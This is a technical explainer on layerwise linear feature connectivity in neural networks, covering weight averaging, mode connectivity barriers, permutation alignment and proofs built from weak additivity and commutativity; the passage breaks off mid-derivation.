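# Layerwise linear feature connectivity: when averaging two networks' weights also averages their internal features

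## What happens when the weights of two trained networks are averaged

Averaging the weights of two trained neural networks, number by number, produces a third network. For some pairs, the activity at every layer of this third network is also an average of the activity in the first two, up to a change of scale. This property is called layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) named it in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* and reported it in image classifiers. They built on linear mode connectivity (LMC), an older and weaker property that concerns only how well the averaged network performs.

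Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, mention that weight averaging has been used to reach record accuracy on ImageNet (a large benchmark of labelled photographs), make fine-tuned models more robust, and merge models trained on separate datasets. It is less obvious why averaging works, since a network's output is a very nonlinear function of its weights.

### Layers, weights and features

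A feedforward network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple function to each entry. Here that function is mostly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, layer $\ell$ computes

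$$\tilde{h}^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \max(0, \tilde{h}^{(\ell)}),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the input itself. Each entry of the vector belongs to one neuron. The numbers before the ReLU are the pre-activations, the numbers after it are the activations, and the whole vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is that layer's *feature*. In a classifier the last layer gives one number per class, called a logit, and the largest logit decides the predicted label.

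Training adjusts a network's weights and biases, together written $\theta$, to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes many small steps, each computed on a small random batch of examples. The batch order and the random distortions applied to images differ from run to run, so two runs end at different weights. The weights at the end of a run are called a *mode*. A and B below are two modes of the same architecture.

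### The line and the barrier

The networks on the straight line between A and B have weights

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

so $\alpha = 1$ gives A, $\alpha = 0$ gives B, and one half gives the plain average. To test for LMC, researchers evaluate the loss at points along this line and look for a hump. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, defined the barrier as the greatest height of that hump above the straight line that joins the two endpoint losses:

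$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\big[\,L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\,\big].$$

If this is close to zero, A and B are linearly mode connected. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, earlier subtracted the mean of the two endpoint values instead. The choice matters only if those values differ. Suppose A has an error rate of 10%, B has 30%, and the error rises evenly between them. The earlier formula gives a barrier of 10 percentage points, and the later one gives zero.

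Some papers measure the loss along the line and others the error rate, and the two can disagree. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks and got test accuracy comparable to that of the originals, but the test loss remained higher. Halving all of a network's logits, for example, leaves the largest one largest, so the predicted labels stay the same, but the usual classification loss changes because it also depends on how confident the outputs are. Ito and colleagues fitted one rescaling constant on a fifth of the test set, and the loss barrier on the other four fifths then shrank towards zero as the networks got wider. Zhou and colleagues define LMC in terms of test error. Frankle and colleagues also use error, and treat anything under 2% as no barrier.

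### Why the average usually fails

The barrier between two independently trained deep networks tends to be close to its maximum. Entezari and colleagues measured roughly 0.90 for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Random guessing among ten classes has an error rate of 0.90, so somewhere on the line between A and B the network does about as well as random guessing. The barrier was only 0.02 for networks with one hidden layer trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an easier dataset, but it rose quickly as they added layers. Loss can still stay low along a curved path between independently trained networks, as earlier work had found.

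Much of the trouble arises because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. For example, suppose network A has one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output, and computes $y = x$. Its first neuron computes ReLU$(x)$, its second computes ReLU$(-x)$, and its output is the first minus the second. Network B is the same network with the two neurons in the opposite order. The incoming weights are then $(1, -1)$ in A and $(-1, 1)$ in B, and so are the outgoing weights. Although A and B compute the same function, averaging them makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

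*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar result at a larger scale. It compares 1,225 pairs of small transformers (the architecture behind current language models), all about 99% accurate on the same mathematical task. The accuracy barriers, measured without reordering neurons, ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 and averaged 0.56. No pair was linearly connected, although a separate analysis indicated that the models compute equivalent functions.

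*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that most known cases of LMC come from pairs of networks that shared the early part of their training or that researchers aligned after training.

### Spawning

To find out how much training two runs have to share before they end up connected, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for $k$ steps, copied it, and trained the copies to the end with different batch orders and image distortions. Zhou and colleagues call this procedure spawning.

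With $k = 0$, the copies share nothing but their initial weights. That was enough only for the smallest network Frankle and colleagues tried, a LeNet on MNIST, where error along the line between the copies rose by less than a percentage point. For all the others, it rose to the level of random guessing. But the shared training can be short. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 needed 2,000 steps (3% of its training) and VGG-16 needed 1,000 (1.5%). On ImageNet, ResNet-50 needed 18 passes through the data (20%).

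Copies made later in training have less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain the result of this experiment. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. So for these networks, the early phase of training determines which connected region a run will end in, regardless of later randomness.

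### Permutation alignment

Spawning can't be used on two networks that have already been trained separately, but B's neurons can be reordered to match A's. Reordering the rows of one layer's weight matrix and its biases, and the columns of the next layer's matrix in the same way, moves B to a different point in weight space without changing its function. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in wide enough networks, most solutions that SGD finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them.

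They could prove this only for networks with one hidden layer at random initialization. For trained networks they searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, a form of guided random search, which removed the barrier for some shallow networks but helped little with deeper ones. So they also argued indirectly, by randomly shuffling the neurons of a single trained network and comparing the barriers between the shuffled copies with those between independently trained networks. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two sets of barriers looked very similar. For deep networks this is weak evidence, since both kinds of barrier are near the level of random guessing, and the barrier between two unrelated networks might well be too. The agreement in shallow networks is stronger evidence, because there the barrier rises and falls with width in the same way for both.

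*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced better search methods. Trying every ordering is infeasible because a ResNet-50 has about $10^{55109}$ of them. Two of the paper's methods are relevant below.

*Weight matching* picks the ordering that minimises the sum of squared differences between A's weights and B's. It needs no data. Because the ordering of one layer affects how well the next layer can fit, choosing the best orderings for all layers together is NP-hard (no efficient exact method is known). Ainsworth and colleagues therefore improve one layer's ordering at a time, holding its neighbours fixed, until nothing changes.

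*Activation matching* runs both networks on the same examples and pairs neurons that respond similarly. Within each layer, it reorders B's neurons to minimize the squared distance between B's features and A's. Here each layer is a separate problem that can be solved exactly and quickly.

The two methods gave similar results, though weight matching was orders of magnitude faster. Using weight matching on CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, which were ResNet-20s widened 32 times. At normal width a barrier remained, and on ImageNet they reduced it by at most 67%. These failures do not refute the conjecture, because a good ordering may exist that the search did not find. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no ordering connects, though SGD would not reach them. LMC therefore depends on how the networks were trained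 as well as on their architecture.

Jordan and colleagues found that the remaining barriers arise partly because the averaged network's activations vary too little. Alignment pairs similar neurons, but the correlation between partners is typically only about 0.4. In the first layer, A, B and the averaged network all receive the same input, so the average's pre-activations are exactly the average of A's and B's. The mean of two equally variable signals with correlation $\rho$ has $(1+\rho)/2$ times their variance, so at $\rho = 0.4$ a single layer loses 30% of the variance. Jordan and colleagues note that this calculation is not rigorous for deeper layers, but their measurements show the loss building up. By the last layers of an averaged 35-layer network, the activations hardly vary with the input, which makes it hard to tell one image from another. Shifting and rescaling the neurons' activations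 to restore their usual mean and variance cut the barrier between aligned ResNet-50s on ImageNet from 76% to 20%.

Alignment has other limits. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence mostly concerns pairs of networks, and that an ordering of B that connects it to A need not connect it to a third network. In transformers, reordering alone often leaves a barrier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) reached low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers, and between GPT-2 language models, by also allowing other changes that preserve a network's function, such as rotations of its internal vectors.

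Surprisingly, Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks did not need to be aligned before averaging. At 32 times the normal width, averaging two ResNet-20s lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.7 points without reordering and by 5.1 points after weight matching. The results varied too much between runs to conclude that matching does harm, but the 5.1-point loss is hard to reconcile with the zero barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues reported at the same width.

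### What a flat line leaves open

Suppose the line is flat at an error rate of 6% on 10,000 test images. We then know that 600 predictions are wrong, but not which 600, or how the network arrived at the other 9,400. Zhou and colleagues make the same point by contrasting loss or accuracy, "a single scalar value", with features, which have many dimensions for every input and every layer.

Many different internal computations can produce the same score. Entezari and colleagues note that a network with more weights than its task requires can fit the training data with functions that behave very differently on other inputs. A and B might rely on different properties of an image and still score alike. Their midpoint might match both scores through a different computation from either of theirs.

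The barrier also records only the height of the worst point on the curve, so it cannot show improvements elsewhere. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked at the ends of the line instead. They aligned pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times normal width and moved one tenth of the way from one network towards the other, which raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. The same step between unaligned pairs lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step towards random weights barely changed it. The gain is tiny, but it depends on the other network being trained and aligned.

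There is also reason to doubt that an averaged network's features are the average of the two networks' features. From the second layer on, averaged weights multiply features that are already mixtures. Even if those features were the exact mean of A's and B's, half of the terms in the product would be A's weights applied to B's features or B's weights applied to A's, combinations that occurred in neither training run. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, and the next layer takes the result as input. The error curve could stay flat even if the intermediate features were far from the average, provided that the correct logit was still the largest. Zhou and colleagues asked how each layer's features change as $\alpha$ moves from 0 to 1 between two networks whose error stays flat.

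## The definition of layerwise linear feature connectivity and what it implies

Zhou and colleagues state LLFC as an exact condition. Two modes $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of a network with $L$ layers satisfy LLFC on a dataset $D$ if, for every layer $\ell$ from 1 to $L$ and every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, there is a number $c > 0$ such that

$$c\, f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) = \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

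Here $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ is the matrix of layer-$\ell$ features that the network with weights $\theta$ produces on $D$, with one column per input. The left side has the features of the network whose weights are the average of A's and B's, while the right side has the average of the features that A and B produce separately. The last layer's features, $f^{(L)}$, are the logits.

The definition constrains the direction of the midpoint network's feature but not its length. Suppose that for some input A's feature is $(3, 1)$ and B's is $(1, 3)$, so their mean is $(2, 2)$. If the midpoint network produces $(2, 2)$, the equation holds with $c = 1$. If it produces $(1, 1)$, the equation holds with $c = 2$. If it produces $(2, 1)$, no value of $c$ satisfies the equation.

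The factor $c$ may vary with the layer and with $\alpha$. Taken literally, the definition requires the same $c$ for every input, because the equation relates whole matrices. But in their experiments Zhou and colleagues compare directions one input at a time, which in effect gives each input its own $c$. This difference matters for the loss but not for the error rate.

### Why there is a scale factor

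Zhou and colleagues prove that LLFC holds with $c = 1$ under two idealized conditions. Real networks meet those conditions only approximately, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the need for $c$ to the errors that build up as a result. They report that a scale factor described their networks much better than alternatives such as an additive error term. The factor is therefore an empirical fit, and no theory predicts its value.

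Scaling by $c$ can correct for features that shrink towards zero, but not for features that shrink towards a nonzero mean. The loss of variation that Jordan and colleagues found in averaged networks can therefore explain $c > 1$ only if the features shrink towards zero. Suppose the averaged features for two images are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. If the midpoint network produces $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, then $c = 2$ restores the match. If its features instead move halfway towards their common mean of $(3, 3)$, they become $(3.5, 2.5)$ and $(2.5, 3.5)$. These vectors point in different directions from the averaged features, so no value of $c$ can restore the match.

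The factor also doesn't change the network, unlike the rescaling that Jordan and colleagues apply. They acknowledge that their corrected network is no longer a strict linear interpolation.

Other papers treat $c$ differently. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) defines LLFC with an equals sign and no $c$. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the proportional definition and uses a new name, cross-task linearity, for the approximate-equality version, applied to models fine-tuned on different tasks. A pair of networks can therefore satisfy one paper's definition of LLFC but not another's.

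### An example with the absolute value

With output weights of $(1, 1)$, the two-neuron networks from the earlier example compute $f(x) = |x|$. A again has input weights $(1, -1)$ and B has $(-1, 1)$. For the input $x = 2$, interpolation gives:

| $\alpha$ | Hidden feature of the interpolated network | Average of A's and B's hidden features | Output of the interpolated network | Average of A's and B's outputs |
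|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The input weights cancel at the midpoint, as before, and LMC fails. LLFC fails too, at both layers, because no multiple of zero equals $(1, 1)$ or 2.

In the row for $\alpha = 3/4$, the interpolated network computes $|x|/2$, so its output layer satisfies the equation exactly, with $c = 2$ for every input. Its hidden layer does not, because $(1, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ point in different directions. The definition has to require the equation at every layer because it can hold at the output and still fail at an earlier layer.

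Swapping B's two neurons changes its input weights to $(1, -1)$ and leaves its output weights at $(1, 1)$. B now has the same weights as A, so every network on the line is identical, and both LMC and LLFC hold with $c = 1$.

Networks A and B satisfy the definition trivially if they have identical features on the data at every layer, even if their weights differ. Where a shared activation is positive, both pre-activations equal it, and so does their average. Where it is zero, neither pre-activation is positive, so their average isn't either, and the ReLU returns zero. Applying this argument layer by layer from the input shows that the interpolated network has the same features as A and B. A test of LLFC is therefore informative only if A's and B's features differ, and Zhou and colleagues measure that difference as a baseline.

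### What LLFC implies for the error

Zhou and colleagues link the two kinds of connectivity in their Lemma 1. If A and B satisfy LLFC on a dataset, and each has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on it, then every network on the line between them has an error rate of at most $2\epsilon$.

To prove it, take an input that both A and B classify correctly. In each network the logit of the correct class, $z_y$, is larger than any other logit $z_j$. Multiplying A's inequality by $\alpha$ and B's by $1-\alpha$ and adding them gives

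$$\alpha z^A_y + (1-\alpha) z^B_y > \alpha z^A_j + (1-\alpha) z^B_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq y,$$

so the averaged logits also favour the correct class. By LLFC at the last layer, the interpolated network's logits are these averages divided by $c$. Dividing by a positive number keeps the order, so the interpolated network is right as well. It can only be wrong on inputs that A or B gets wrong, and those make up at most $\epsilon + \epsilon$ of the data.

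The published proof leaves $c$ out and writes the last-layer condition as an exact equality. The argument still works with $c$ included because $c$ is positive, even if $c$ differs from input to input. It uses only the last layer, so the bound would hold even if the hidden layers violated the equation completely.

The bound is also weak. If A and B each have an error rate of 8%, it allows an error rate of 16% in between. For example, A might be wrong on eight of 100 inputs in two classes, and B on eight others. Suppose that on each of these sixteen inputs, the network that is wrong prefers the wrong class by 3 logit units, and the other prefers the right class by only 1. The average of their logits then favors the wrong class by 1 unit, so the midpoint network is wrong on all sixteen. A pair can therefore satisfy LLFC perfectly and still have an error barrier of 8 percentage points, well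 above the 2% that Frankle and colleagues tolerated.

Zhou and colleagues trained a pair of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with error rates of 8.69% and 8.58%, so the lemma limits the error on the line between them to 17.27%. For a pair of small networks on MNIST, with error rates of 1.90% and 1.77%, the limit is 3.67%. So the lemma comes close to guaranteeing LMC only when the endpoints are very accurate. The limit is tighter if A and B make the same mistakes, because the error can't exceed the fraction of inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. If each network had an error rate of 8% and half of its errors were shared with the other, the limit would be 12%.

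The definition also allows the error to fall. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the logits are $(2, 3, 0)$ in A and $(2, 0, 3)$ in B. Both networks predict the wrong class, but the mean of their logits is $(2, 1.5, 1.5)$, which gives the correct one. LLFC at the last layer makes the interpolated network predict like an ensemble that averages A's and B's logits, and such an ensemble can be better or worse than its members.

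The lemma is probably more useful for showing that LLFC fails. If the error somewhere on the line exceeds the sum of the endpoint errors, LLFC must fail at the last layer. This applies to the independently trained CIFAR-10 networks that Entezari and colleagues measured, whose error between the endpoints rose to about the level of random guessing.

### What LLFC implies for the loss

The result for the loss is tighter, but it needs $c = 1$. The usual classification loss is the cross-entropy, which for logits $z$ and correct class $y$ is

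$$\mathcal{L}(z, y) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y.$$

It is convex in the logits, which means that its value at a weighted average of two logit vectors is never above the same weighted average of its two values. (It isn't convex in the weights, which is why barriers exist in the first place.) If $c = 1$ at the last layer, the interpolated network's logits are exactly the average of A's and B's, so for every input

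$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha z^A + (1-\alpha) z^B,\, y) \le \alpha \mathcal{L}(z^A, y) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(z^B, y).$$

Averaging over the dataset gives $L(\theta_\alpha) \le \alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)$. The loss curve never rises above the straight line between its endpoints, so the barrier is zero. In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues state this as a theorem for any convex loss and two modes with equal loss. They also assume exact equality, because proportional features would not be enough.

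In the example with 100 inputs, the midpoint doubled the error but has a lower loss than the endpoints, because its mistakes are less confident. Each endpoint is wrong by 3 units on half of the sixteen disputed inputs, where the cross-entropy is 3.05, and right by 1 unit on the other half, where it is 0.31, so its average is 1.68. The midpoint is wrong by 1 unit on all sixteen, which gives a cross-entropy of 1.31.

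When $c$ is far from 1, the reverse can happen. Suppose the averaged logit for the correct class is 5 units above that of one rival, for a loss of 0.007. With $c = 5$, the gap in the interpolated network is only 1 unit and the loss rises to 0.31, although the prediction is still right. As $c$ grows further, all the logits approach zero and the loss approaches the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for ten classes. A very small $c$ is harmful too, because it magnifies mistakes. If the averaged logit for the correct class is 1 unit below the rival's, the loss is 1.31, but with $c = 1/5$ the gap in the interpolated network grows to 5 units and the loss to 5.01.

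Very wide networks seem to be an extreme case. Ito and colleagues propose that they follow a pattern called layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity, in which the interpolated network's feature at layer $\ell$ is $\alpha^\ell$ times A's feature plus $(1-\alpha)^\ell$ times B's. If this held exactly, A's and B's features would each have a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ at the midpoint instead of 1/2, so $c$ would be $2^{\ell-1}$, or 512 at the tenth layer. It would then make sense that their averaged networks recovered accuracy but needed a rescaling constant to recover the loss. Multiplying the logits by $c$ would restore the exact average, and the convexity argument would apply again. But a single constant can do this only if $c$ is the same for all inputs, and measuring directions one input at a time can't establish that.

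### In what sense LLFC is stronger

Zhou and colleagues call LLFC strictly stronger than LMC. For accurate networks, LLFC limits the error on the line, but LMC does not imply LLFC. The absolute-value network gives a counterexample if A and B each get a third hidden neuron with input weight 1 and both use output weights $(0, 0, 1)$. Every network on the line then computes ReLU$(x)$, so error and loss are constant along the line and LMC holds. But for $x = 2$ the midpoint's hidden feature is $(0, 0, 2)$, while the average of A's and B's is $(1, 1, 2)$, so LLFC fails because of two neurons that have no effect on the output.

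Zhou and colleagues report that linearly connected pairs also satisfy LLFC "in nearly all the layers". This is therefore an experimental finding, and there is no proof that it must hold.

LLFC is not a stronger condition than LMC for inaccurate networks. If A and B each have an error rate of 50%, Lemma 1 allows the interpolated network to have an error rate of up to 100%. LMC also requires A and B to perform about equally well, while LLFC has no performance requirement. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 paper contains pairs that satisfy LLFC but not LMC, because the two models were fine-tuned on different tasks and may not perform equally well on the same task.

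### What the definition leaves open

LLFC is relative to a dataset, and the definition does not specify which one. Consider a first layer with two neurons. The first outputs 1 for every input in both networks. The second computes ReLU$(x)$ in A and ReLU$(x-2)$ in B, so at the midpoint it computes ReLU$(x-1)$. For any $x \le 0$ or $x \ge 2$, the midpoint's feature is the mean of A's and B's. But at $x = 1$, the midpoint produces $(1, 0)$ and the mean is $(1, 0.5)$. This pair therefore satisfies the condition at this layer only on datasets with no inputs between 0 and 2. Zhou and colleagues use the test set that goes with the training data, so they do not examine unusual inputs.

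The same pair also shows that it matters whether features are taken before or after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the midpoint's second neuron has the value $x - 1$, which is the mean of $x$ and $x - 2$ for every input. First-layer pre-activations average exactly for any two networks, so testing them would reveal nothing. Zhou and colleagues take features after the nonlinearity, where the property can fail even in the first layer.

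The definition also has an equals sign and no tolerance, though trained networks only ever satisfy it approximately. Zhou and colleagues leave an approximate version to future research. For the last layer, a simple one follows from the proof of Lemma 1. Suppose that, after multiplication by $c$, each of the interpolated network's logits is within $\delta$ of the average. The gap between two logits can then change by at most $2\delta$, so

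$$\text{error on the line} \;\le\; 2\epsilon + \text{share of inputs whose averaged logits favour the correct class by at most } 2\delta.$$

How small $\delta$ has to be therefore depends on how many inputs have their top two logits nearly tied. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the part of the interpolated feature perpendicular to the average is still 14% as long as the feature itself. At the last layer, that can be enough to change the prediction on a nearly tied input.

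## Proofs that two conditions produce feature connectivity

In each layer, the ReLU and the mixing of one network's weights with the other's features could each move an averaged network's features away from the average of A's and B's. Zhou and colleagues give one condition to prevent each effect, *weak additivity* for the ReLU and *commutativity* for the weights, and prove that the two together produce LLFC with $c = 1$.

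### Weak additivity

Let $\tilde{H}_A$ and $\tilde{H}_B$ be the matrices of pre-activations that A and B produce at some layer, with one column per input. Weak additivity requires that at every layer, and for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1,

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha \tilde{H}_A + (1-\alpha)\tilde{H}_B\big) = \alpha \max(0, \tilde{H}_A) + (1-\alpha)\max(0, \tilde{H}_B).$$

The equation applies to each neuron and each input separately, so it is enough to consider two pre-activations, $a$ in network A and $b$ in network B. If neither is negative, the ReLU changes nothing and the two sides agree. If neither is positive, both sides are zero. But if $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative, the right side is $\alpha a$ and the left side is smaller, because it includes $b$ in the average before applying the ReLU. The difference is the smaller of $\alpha a$ and $(1-\alpha)|b|$, which is positive for every $\alpha$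 strictly between 0 and 1. So for the ReLU, weak additivity means that no neuron has pre-activations of opposite sign in A and B on the same input.

A neuron's pre-activation can differ in size between the two networks, such as 0.1 in A and 10 in B. The neuron can also switch on for one image and off for the next, as long as it does so in both networks.

The absolute-value networks from the previous section violate the condition as badly as possible. For $x = 2$ the pre-activations are $(2, -2)$ in A and $(-2, 2)$ in B, so both neurons have opposite signs in the two networks. At the midpoint each neuron outputs 0 instead of 1, the average of its activations in A and B.

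Sign conflicts can only make the interpolated activations too small, so on their own they would raise the scale factor $c$ above 1.

### Commutativity and the one-layer error

Now let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the two networks' weight matrices at a layer, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the features coming in from the layer below. Commutativity requires that

$$W_A H_A + W_B H_B = W_A H_B + W_B H_A.$$

If the networks swap inputs at this layer, the sum of the two outputs stays the same. Moving everything to one side and factoring gives a more useful form:

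$$(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B) = 0.$$

The first layer always satisfies this, since both networks receive the same input. A later layer satisfies it if the two networks have equal weights or equal features there, or if their features differ only in directions that the weight difference maps to zero. For example, take a single neuron with weights $(1, 3)$ in A and $(1, 1)$ in B, and let the incoming features be $(4, 1)$ in A and $(2, 1)$ in B. The weights differ only in their second entry and the features only in their first, so the product of the differences is zero. The neuron outputs 7 in A and 3 in B. At the midpoint, its weights are $(1, 2)$. If its incoming features are the average, $(3, 1)$, it outputs 5, which is halfway between 7 and 3.

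If the product is not zero, it gives the exact error that one layer adds before the nonlinearity. Suppose that the interpolated network's incoming features are exactly $\alpha H_A + (1-\alpha)H_B$. Multiplying them by the interpolated weights gives

$$\alpha^2 W_A H_A + (1-\alpha)^2 W_B H_B + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big(W_A H_B + W_B H_A\big).$$

The target is $\alpha W_A H_A + (1-\alpha) W_B H_B$. Since $\alpha - \alpha^2$ and $(1-\alpha) - (1-\alpha)^2$ both equal $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, subtracting leaves

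$$\text{average} - \text{interpolated} = \alpha(1-\alpha)(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B).$$

Biases drop out because they average exactly. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is zero at both endpoints and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at the midpoint. At $\alpha = 1/4$ it is still three quarters of that maximum.

If B's feature is instead $(4, 0)$, the features differ by $(0, 1)$ and the product is 2, so the formula predicts an error of 0.5 at the midpoint. The outputs are now 7 and 4, with a mean of 5.5, but the midpoint neuron outputs $(1, 2) \cdot (4, 0.5) = 5$.

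### Theorem 1

The proof combines the two conditions by induction over the layers.

1. At layer 0, A, B and the interpolated network all have the raw input as their feature, so the interpolated feature is trivially the average.
2. Assume that the interpolated network's features at layer $\ell - 1$ are the average of A's and B's. By commutativity, the one-layer error is zero, so its pre-activations at layer $\ell$ are the average of theirs.
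3. By weak additivity, the ReLU of that average is the average of the two ReLUs. The features at layer $\ell$ are therefore the average as well.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to layer $L$ gives

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) = \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B) \quad \text{for every layer and every } \alpha.$$

Zhou and colleagues write that the result adapts easily to any feedforward architecture. This is true for convolutions, because a convolution is a linear map and can be written as a matrix. Normalization layers are less straightforward because they divide by a standard deviation, which neither condition covers.

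The proof requires both conditions. In the absolute-value networks, A and B both have output weights $(1, 1)$, so commutativity holds at both layers, but the midpoint still outputs zero because of the sign conflicts.

### How close the theorem comes to restating LLFC

The conditions are sufficient for LLFC but not necessary, because LLFC allows a scale factor. For example, suppose networks A and B each have one hidden neuron and two outputs, and the input $x$ is positive. In A, the hidden weight is 1 and the output weights are $(3, 6)$. In B, the hidden weight is 3 and the output weights are $(1, 2)$. Both networks output $(3x, 6x)$. The midpoint network has a hidden weight of 2 and output weights of $(2, 4)$, so it outputs $(4x, 8x)$. LLFC holds at the output with $c = 3/4$, even though commutativity fails there.

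Very wide networks may be a real case where the midpoint's features have the right direction even though commutativity is badly violated. If the cross terms $W_A H_B$ and $W_B H_A$ vanished instead of matching the other two terms, the midpoint's second-layer pre-activations would be a quarter of $W_A H_A + W_B H_B$ instead of half (ignoring biases). Layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity predicts this result, which has the right direction with $c = 2$.

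With $c = 1$, the conditions are nearly necessary. If the interpolated features equal the average at every layer and for every $\alpha$, then a neuron with $a > 0 > b$ has interpolated pre-activation $\alpha a + (1-\alpha) b - \alpha(1-\alpha)\delta$, where $\delta$ is its entry in the product $(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B)$. This must equal $\alpha a$, so $b = \alpha\delta$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is impossible for fixed $b$ and $\delta$. So weak additivity must hold. By the same reasoning, $\delta$ must be zero for any neuron that is active in at least one of the networks, so commutativity can fail only for neurons that are inactive in both.

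*Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* derives commutativity in full by applying LLFC to the linear step and the ReLU separately. It therefore assumes LLFC for the pre-activations too, and under that assumption the two conditions are equivalent to exact LLFC. Theorem 1 is better read as a translation of LLFC into statements about single layers than as an explanation of it. This is useful because signs and matrix products are easier to measure and reason about. But neither condition involves training, so we still need an explanation of why SGD produces networks that satisfy them.

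The same paper also defines A and B as having *functionally equivalent features* if, after an invertible transformation at each layer, A's next layer maps B's features to B's next features. It claims that LMC implies this, with permutations as the transformations. The proof has two gaps. It assumes LLFC with $c = 1$, although the proposition assumes only LMC. It also concludes from $(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B) = 0$ that A's layer and B's layer give the same output on B's features, which would require $(W_A - W_B) H_B = 0$.

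The neuron with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$ is a counterexample to that last step. The product there is zero, but B's feature $(2, 1)$ gives 5 under A's weights and 3 under B's. At the first layer, where the product is zero for any weights at all, the step would imply that A and B have identical features. LLFC therefore doesn't establish that the two networks' features are interchangeable. (The paper's practical method, which merges redundant neurons within one network, does not depend on this proof. It cut a VGG-16 to 23% of its parameters while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% to 91.8%.)

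### When the conditions hold only approximately

Trained networks satisfy the two conditions only approximately, but the steps of the induction also give a simple bound for that case. For one input, let $e_\ell$ be the distance between the interpolated network's feature at layer $\ell$ and the average of A's and B's. The ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so

$$e_\ell \;\le\; \|W_\alpha\|\, e_{\ell-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big\|(W_A - W_B)(h_A - h_B)\big\| + r_\ell,$$

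where $W_\alpha$ is the interpolated weight matrix, $\|W_\alpha\|$ is the most it can stretch a vector, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the incoming features, and $r_\ell$ is the size of the shortfall from sign conflicts.

Each layer adds its own error and may also magnify errors from earlier layers. If every matrix could double an error, a small error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over the next ten layers. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel, but small violations at each layer don't guarantee good agreement at the end of a deep network. The bound also doesn't explain why the accumulated error should look like a change of scale rather than direction, as Zhou and colleagues observed.

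### Reading Git Re-Basin as a search for commutativity

Zhou and colleagues use the factored form of commutativity to explain why permutation alignment works. Reordering B's neurons changes both factors, and each of the two matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* targets one of them:

| Method | What it minimizes | Factor of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matching | Squared distance between A's and B's weights, summed over layers | $W_A - W_B$ |
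| Activation matching | Squared distance between A's and B's features, summed over layers | $H_A - H_B$ |

The size of the product is at most the product of the two factors' sizes, so shrinking either factor lowers the upper bound on the one-layer error.

This account leaves out weak additivity. In the absolute-value networks, swapping B's neurons repairs LLFC, but commutativity already held before the swap. The swap works by removing the sign conflict. Activation matching probably helps in this way more generally, since it pairs neurons that are active on the same inputs.

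It would be more direct to choose the ordering that minimizes the product itself. Let $P$ reorder B's neurons in the layer below. Expanding the squared size of the product then gives, among other terms,

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(P^\top W_A^\top W_A\, P\, H_B H_B^\top\big).$$

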